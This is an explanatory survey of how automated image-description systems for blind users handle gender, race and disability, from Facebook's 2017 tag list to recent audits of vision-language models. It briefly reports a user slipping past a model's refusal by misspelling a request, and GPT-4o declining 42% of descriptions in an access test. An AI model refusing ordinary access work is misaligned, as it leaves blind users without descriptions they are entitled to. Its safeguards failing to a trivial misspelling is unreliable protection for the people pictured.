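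The alternative also needs a person to write the description. A prompt could help people who forget, but it can't help with old photos or with posters who ignore it. The American Foundation for the Blind notes that AI tools can now explain images to blind people conversationally and in real time, far beyond what fixed alt text offers. But Xie and colleagues attribute Be My AI's errors about people to its reliance on stereotypical visual cues, which is close to what the 2021 participants feared.

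### Bennett's later work

In *Centering Disability Rights in US Tech Policy 35 Years After ADA* (Aboulafia, 2025), a podcast discussion, Bennett described research on how generative AI represents disabled people and how new accessibility tools affect different groups. Two of her accessibility studies bear on the 2021 proposal to have software help human describers. One of them, *From Provenance to Aberrations* (Das, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2024), which she co-authored at Google, asked 16 sighted people who make AI-generated images and 16 screen reader users to compare descriptions of those images. It suggests that image-making tools could draft a description for the creator to edit, and could also flag subjective language and propose more tentative wording.

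The screen reader users in that study often preferred neutral wording. For one image, the captioning software wrote "a woman's face" and the creator wrote "closeup of a face", and one user chose the creator's wording as safer. Another objected to describing a figure beside a tombstone as sad, since nobody could know that. These preferences resemble those of the 2021 participants, but most AI-generated images don't show a real person whom a description could misgender.

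*Cynthia Bennett*, Google Research's page listing her publications, includes a study of ADCanvas, a system that helps blind and low-vision people write audio descriptions for their own videos. Its 12 participants used an AI agent for information and first drafts, then checked and edited the results. In the 2021 proposal, by contrast, the human describer was usually sighted. Other abstracts on the page cover a classification of harms that language models cause trans and non-binary people, and focus groups in which disabled people found that image generators reduced them to stereotypes. None of them addresses whether software should state the race or gender of a person in a photograph.

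In the abstract of her MIT CSAIL talk, *Accessibility and Disability Considerations for Responsible AI*, Bennett accepts that generative AI can remove some access barriers for disabled people, but argues that its poor portrayal of them "cannot be read separately" from its use for accessibility. This continues the argument she made with Keyes that a tool's benefits to disabled people don't excuse its other effects on them.

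Bennett made her most direct recent statement about who should decide on a release in the podcast discussion with Aboulafia. She said industry should provide access on a large scale when civil society and "the people" deem it appropriate. She saw a conflict of interest when companies set the regulations or control the data, and admitted that her view was idealistic. She did not say how to decide when the people disagree, as her 25 participants had.

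## Setting rules for an automated system and testing what it says

Companies released automated descriptions while people were still arguing about whether they should, and each company had to decide which words its software could use about a person. Facebook's early rules are the easiest to reconstruct because the company explained them in a research paper, *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), and Hanley and colleagues added details from its public statements. Hanley and colleagues did not test the software, so their account covers only what Facebook said the software did.

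### How Facebook built its list

Facebook launched automatic alt text in 2016. The software attached a list of tags to each photo, after the words "Image may contain". To choose the tags, Facebook had 30 people look at photos from a random selection of 200,000 and pick out three to ten prominent concepts in each. Facebook took the 200 most common concepts as candidates and kept 97.

The 103 concepts Facebook removed included gender terms such as "woman" and "boy", because it considered gender too complex and personal to read from a photo. It also removed vague adjectives such as "young" and "happy", and concepts that software had trouble learning, such as "landmark". It kept "baby", "child", "beard" and "jewelry". A blind reader could still guess a person's gender from the word "beard", so the objection that visible detail is not neutral applies to this list too.

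For the concepts that remained, the software showed a tag only if it was at least about 80% confident, or as much as 98% for a few sensitive ones. A Facebook representative told the press that race was one of the sensitive concepts, so the software could in principle tag race, but it could not tag gender at any level of confidence. This distinction is odd, since a photo is not obviously better evidence of someone's race than of their gender.

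Facebook also tried giving a confidence level with each tag, but participants found this "cumbersome and hard to interpret". It considered having the person who posted a photo check the tags first, which is close to the human-assisted approach that Bennett and her co-authors later recommended. Facebook worried that this would make blind users feel indebted, and that posters would spend time checking photos that no blind person ever opened.

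The resulting descriptions gave little detail. For a 2017 exhibition, the artist Lior Zalmanson showed how the system described famous photographs. Its description of President Kennedy in his car, moments before the assassination, was "Ten people, car." Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, called the feature "famously useless in the blind community". The lack of detail was partly due to policy, but Facebook also thought the caption-writing software of the time was too unreliable to use. In January 2021 the company expanded the list to 1,200 concepts, without saying whether its rules on gender or race had changed.

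### Google's ban and Microsoft's exception

Google went further in one respect in 2020, when it changed its Cloud Vision service, which other companies use to label images, to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google explained that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" (VentureBeat, *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*). By that reasoning, better software would not justify bringing the labels back.

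In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring gender, age and emotion. These functions became unavailable to new customers immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft also withdrew detection of smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup, so the change covered some language about appearance as well as identity. One of its reasons was that customers could use such inferences to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

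But Microsoft kept the same functions for "controlled accessibility scenarios", and named its own app Seeing AI as an example. The exception makes sense as a response to misuse, because it stops an employer from using the tool to screen faces but still lets a blind person use it to find out who is in the room. It doesn't prevent wrong labels, though, and Seeing AI can still call a non-binary person a woman, just as the Face service would have. Some of the 2021 participants had objected to companies holding access technology to a lower ethical standard, and this exception comes close to doing that.

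### What a confidence threshold cannot fix

Even a confidence threshold as high as Facebook's 98% can allow many mistakes when the number of photos is large. In an invented example, a platform that attaches a million sensitive labels a day, each 98% likely to be right, would make about 20,000 mistakes a day, compared with 200,000 at 80%. A million labels is plausible, since people were uploading about 350 million images to Facebook each day when Hanley and colleagues wrote. The calculation also assumes that the software's confidence scores are accurate, and they may be less reliable for groups that are rare in the training data.

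An overall rate also doesn't show which people are mislabeled. Suppose the million labels are all for gender, the software can only output "man" or "woman", and 10,000 of the people it labels are non-binary. All 10,000 of them will be mislabeled. If the software labels 99% of everyone else correctly, its overall accuracy will still be 98%.

Raising the confidence threshold would make the software label fewer people, which would spare some non-binary people a wrong label. Any non-binary person it did label would still be mislabeled, because its only options are man and woman, as they were for the services tested in *How Computers See Gender*. The software can be 99% confident that a non-binary person is a woman, since it measures only how closely a face resembles its examples of men and women. Adding "non-binary" as a third label would not help much, because no visible detail reliably indicates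 that someone is non-binary. The two workable rules for a company are to omit gender or to use what the person has said about themselves.

### Accuracy, visibility and relevance

Hanley and colleagues argue that Facebook's reasoning ran together three separate questions about any label:

- **Accuracy:** can the software apply the label correctly?
- **Category:** does the label refer to something with reasonably stable boundaries, and can anyone see it in a photo?
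- **Relevance:** is it useful and appropriate to mention it, given the picture and the person reading?

Their example, "wheelchair", is a much easier label than "woman", "young" or "Asian". A wheelchair is a visible object, people broadly agree on what counts as one, and software can probably recognise most of them with high confidence.

It is still unclear which details about a person are relevant in a given image. A wheelchair may be central to a photo of a protest about inaccessible trains, but mentioning it in a group photo from a birthday party could single out one guest's disability for no reason. Sina Bahram, the museum consultant, says that the wheelchair is critical in certain contexts and may be of no interest in others. The reader's relationship to the person also matters. A close friend already knows about the wheelchair, while someone arranging to meet the person for the first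 time may want to know.

Facebook's method could not deal with this. Its 30 reviewers judged what was prominent in individual photos, but the company turned their answers into a single list that it applied to every photo on the platform. A higher confidence threshold would not have helped, because a system can be 99.9% sure that a photo shows a wheelchair and still have no basis for deciding whether to mention it.

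Google's ban rests on the category question, while Facebook treated race mainly as a matter of accuracy. Hanley and colleagues warn companies against treating a good answer to one question as an answer to all three, as a company does when it advertises more accurate gender recognition.

### Naming people instead of describing them

Face recognition seems to avoid these questions. If the software can identify someone by name, such as "Margot Hanley" in the paper's example, it may not need to choose between "woman" and "long hair". A reader who knows the person can fill in the rest from memory. The software could also look up the gender the person entered on their profile, which would bring the description closer to how they describe themselves.

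Blind users wanted this. Face recognition was one of the features that participants in Facebook's research requested most. Matt King, an accessibility specialist at the company, complained that if everyone else could see that a picture showed Donald Trump, he should be able to know that too. Facebook first held back over privacy and later added names for users who had opted in. (Its parent company, Meta, announced in November 2021 that it was shutting the face recognition system down, which ended this use as well.)

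Hanley and colleagues see two main problems with using opt-in face recognition to name people in images. The practical problem is that a name means little to a reader who doesn't know the person, so outside family photos and social media, names mostly help with public figures. Even a reader who knows the person may want to hear about a change in appearance, such as a new hair colour. The ethical problem is that people may have to opt in to avoid being described wrongly. Someone who wants neither face recognition nor a guessed gender has no good choice, and blind users may feel that they are forcing this decision on their friends.

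The second objection seems more serious, but its strength depends on how the software describes people who refuse. They lose little by refusing if it calls them "a person" and mentions their coat, but they are under real pressure to opt in if it guesses their gender. An opt-in system therefore still needs a good rule for describing everyone it doesn't name.

### What current tools describe

Vision-language models made the old lists of permitted tags largely obsolete, since these models can use any word they have learned. Companies now control descriptions through a model's training and instructions. Outsiders can't inspect these as easily as a list of 97 concepts, and the companies' public statements are brief.

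Be My AI began with more restrictions than its users wanted. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) explained that OpenAI's model might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions for privacy reasons. Blind testers objected that they could not check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. Be My Eyes agreed, and stressed that it wanted the model to describe faces, not identify people.

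According to Be My Eyes' current help page, *Using Be My AI*, the tool can describe pictures containing faces but can't identify people or give "detailed information about them". The page doesn't define "detailed information", but the users whom Xie and colleagues interviewed had heard the tool state people's gender, age and ethnicity.

Be My Eyes doesn't describe faces to users in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act restricts the use of face scans to identify people, and companies have paid hundreds of millions of dollars in lawsuits under it. Be My Eyes believes that describing a face doesn't break this law but is unwilling to take the risk. The law is meant to protect the people pictured, but the risk of a lawsuit keeps blind users from getting descriptions that may be legal.

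Microsoft's *Seeing AI* page advertises "facial characteristics, approximate age, emotion, and more". A tutorial from Lighthouse Guild, an organisation for blind people, also describes estimates of age and expression, and says the app can name people the user has saved by photographing them three times. The user enrols these people, whereas Facebook's system relied on the person pictured to opt in. AppWisp's copy of the Android store listing also mentions an estimate of gender. This copy is weaker evidence than a statement from Microsoft, but it fits the exception the company made in 2022.

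Google made a similar exception for TalkBack, Android's screen reader, which uses Gemini models to describe images. According to Double Tap's *Google Gemini Enables Image Descriptions In Talkback*, Google let TalkBack describe people when the standalone Gemini app did not. In May 2025, Google announced in *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* that users could also ask follow-up questions about an image. Google's help page, *Use image descriptions in TalkBack*, warns that some results may be inaccurate.

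Follow-up questions partly solve the problem of relevance. A reader who wants to know whether anyone in a photo uses a wheelchair can ask, so the first description need not mention it. But the reader has to suspect that there is something to ask about. Tools also still have to select what to include in the first description, and they don't always select well. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave long answers instead of the specific detail users needed.

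The limits developers build into their models can also vary from one request to the next. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested three models on images of people. GPT-4o refused to identify or describe anyone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned "well-defined eyebrows", and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote "She has a fair complexion." The researchers rightly call the last two descriptions vague, but Gemini's still assigns a gender through its pronoun.

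Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, found similar inconsistency within a single model. They built an app on GPT-4o, added no restrictions of their own and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024. One participant was repeatedly refused when asking about gender or eye colour, while two others got answers about their own appearance. Another got past the restriction by accidentally misspelling a request. Users can't plan around a restriction applied this inconsistently, and it doesn't reliably protect the person pictured.

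### Tests of vision-language models

In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) tested how 15 models respond to prompts suggesting that the person pictured may be disabled. They used 200 realistic synthetic images of people at work and in everyday activities. Each model described every image once from a prompt that didn't mention disability, then nine more times from prompts that each suggested a different kind of disability. This gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions per model.

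In the paper's example, the neutral description shows a person working at a computer in a tidy, calm office. When the prompt suggests a mental health condition, the same person seems "withdrawn and tense" and the subdued lighting may reflect emotional strain. Another language model compared the two descriptions in each pair and recorded whether the later one added inferences that nothing visible supported. It also recorded when a model fully or partly declined to describe the image. The researchers then repeated the test with instructions designed to prevent unsupported inferences.

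| Model | Unsupported inference | Declined to describe | Unsupported inference with better instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 0.2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 42% | 0% |

Refusals only partly explain GPT-4o's low rate, which would rise only to about 5% if the pairs in which it declined were left out. But declining 42% of the time is a serious failing in an access tool, and the better instructions barely changed how often it declined. Open stereotyping was rare in most models, so a check for offensive words would have missed most of the problems.

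The test's results apply less broadly to image description than the percentages suggest. Because the disability appeared only in the prompt, the results don't show how a model describes a visible cane or wheelchair. The judge saw only the text and could not check either description against the image, although people with experience of disability reviewed a sample and largely agreed with its verdicts. Developers have also released newer models since the test.

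The findings matter most for systems that take information from a person's profile, as some of the 2021 participants suggested for pronouns. If someone states that they are deaf and wants descriptions to include it, a model given this fact may also invent feelings or limitations. The large improvement from better instructions suggests that developers can prevent much of this if they test for it.

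*Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions* (Glazko and Mankoff, 2025) includes a small test in which the models had only the picture. With permission, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini and Be My Eyes an unaltered photo of a non-binary, autistic person in a gender-neutral suit and glasses. The tools mostly described the person as a woman. Gemini avoided gender in its first reply, but not when the researchers then asked for a story, a biography and an introduction. None of the tools mentioned a disability.

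The two results are different, though Glazko and Mankoff treat both as failures to represent the person. The tools guessed at gender when they could have written "person", and they guessed wrong. Autism isn't visible, so a tool that left it out described the photo correctly, and one that inferred it from someone's face or posture would have done something much worse. One photo can't show how often tools misgender people, but it does show that the problem persisted in products people were using years after Google and Facebook had ruled out gender labels elsewhere.

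### Whether blind readers can catch the errors

A wrong description does less harm if the reader can tell that it may be wrong. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app's first descriptions were good, and 92% contained no invented details. Its answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions that the photo could answer, the app got 22.2% wholly or partly wrong and declined another 10.8%. Participants still rated their trust in the app at an average of 3.76 out of 5.

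Participants usually discovered mistakes by acting on an answer or asking someone sighted. One man asked the app whether his cheese had blue mold. The app reported none, but a friend nearby confirmed that there was some. A wrong gender is harder to discover this way because the reader may never meet the person or hear the mistake corrected. Participants seldom used the app to describe people, so the 22.2% is not an error rate for gender or race. They were also experienced users, and newcomers might be even more trusting.

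Chen and colleagues tested a remedy based on blind users' existing practice of running the same picture through several apps. Fifteen blind participants looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. They got a single description for some images and nine for others, three from each of three models. The nine came either as a list or merged into a summary of where the models' descriptions agreed and differed.

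Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image when they had one description and 2.62 when they had the merged version. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 to 3.93 out of 7. Across the study, false alarms rose from 5 to 13, but correctly flagged factual errors rose from 7 to 63.

The 4.9 does not mean that participants became 4.9 times better at spotting a given error, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more mistakes. The researchers had also asked participants to look for errors, which people rarely do while scrolling through social media. Even though they had been asked to look and regularly used AI descriptions, participants flagged only about one claim for every two images when given a single description. One participant judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no hedging, though it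 was among the least accurate in the study.

Comparing models' answers exposes disagreements, so it helps least when the models make the same mistake. Participants trusted claims that the models agreed on, and one said she felt "pretty secure" about them. That is reasonable for a detail like the colour of a chair, but it could be misleading for gender, because models that have learned the same visual stereotypes will tend to make the same guess. In Glazko and Mankoff's test, most of the answers described a woman, and Gemini's gender-neutral first reply did not contradict them.
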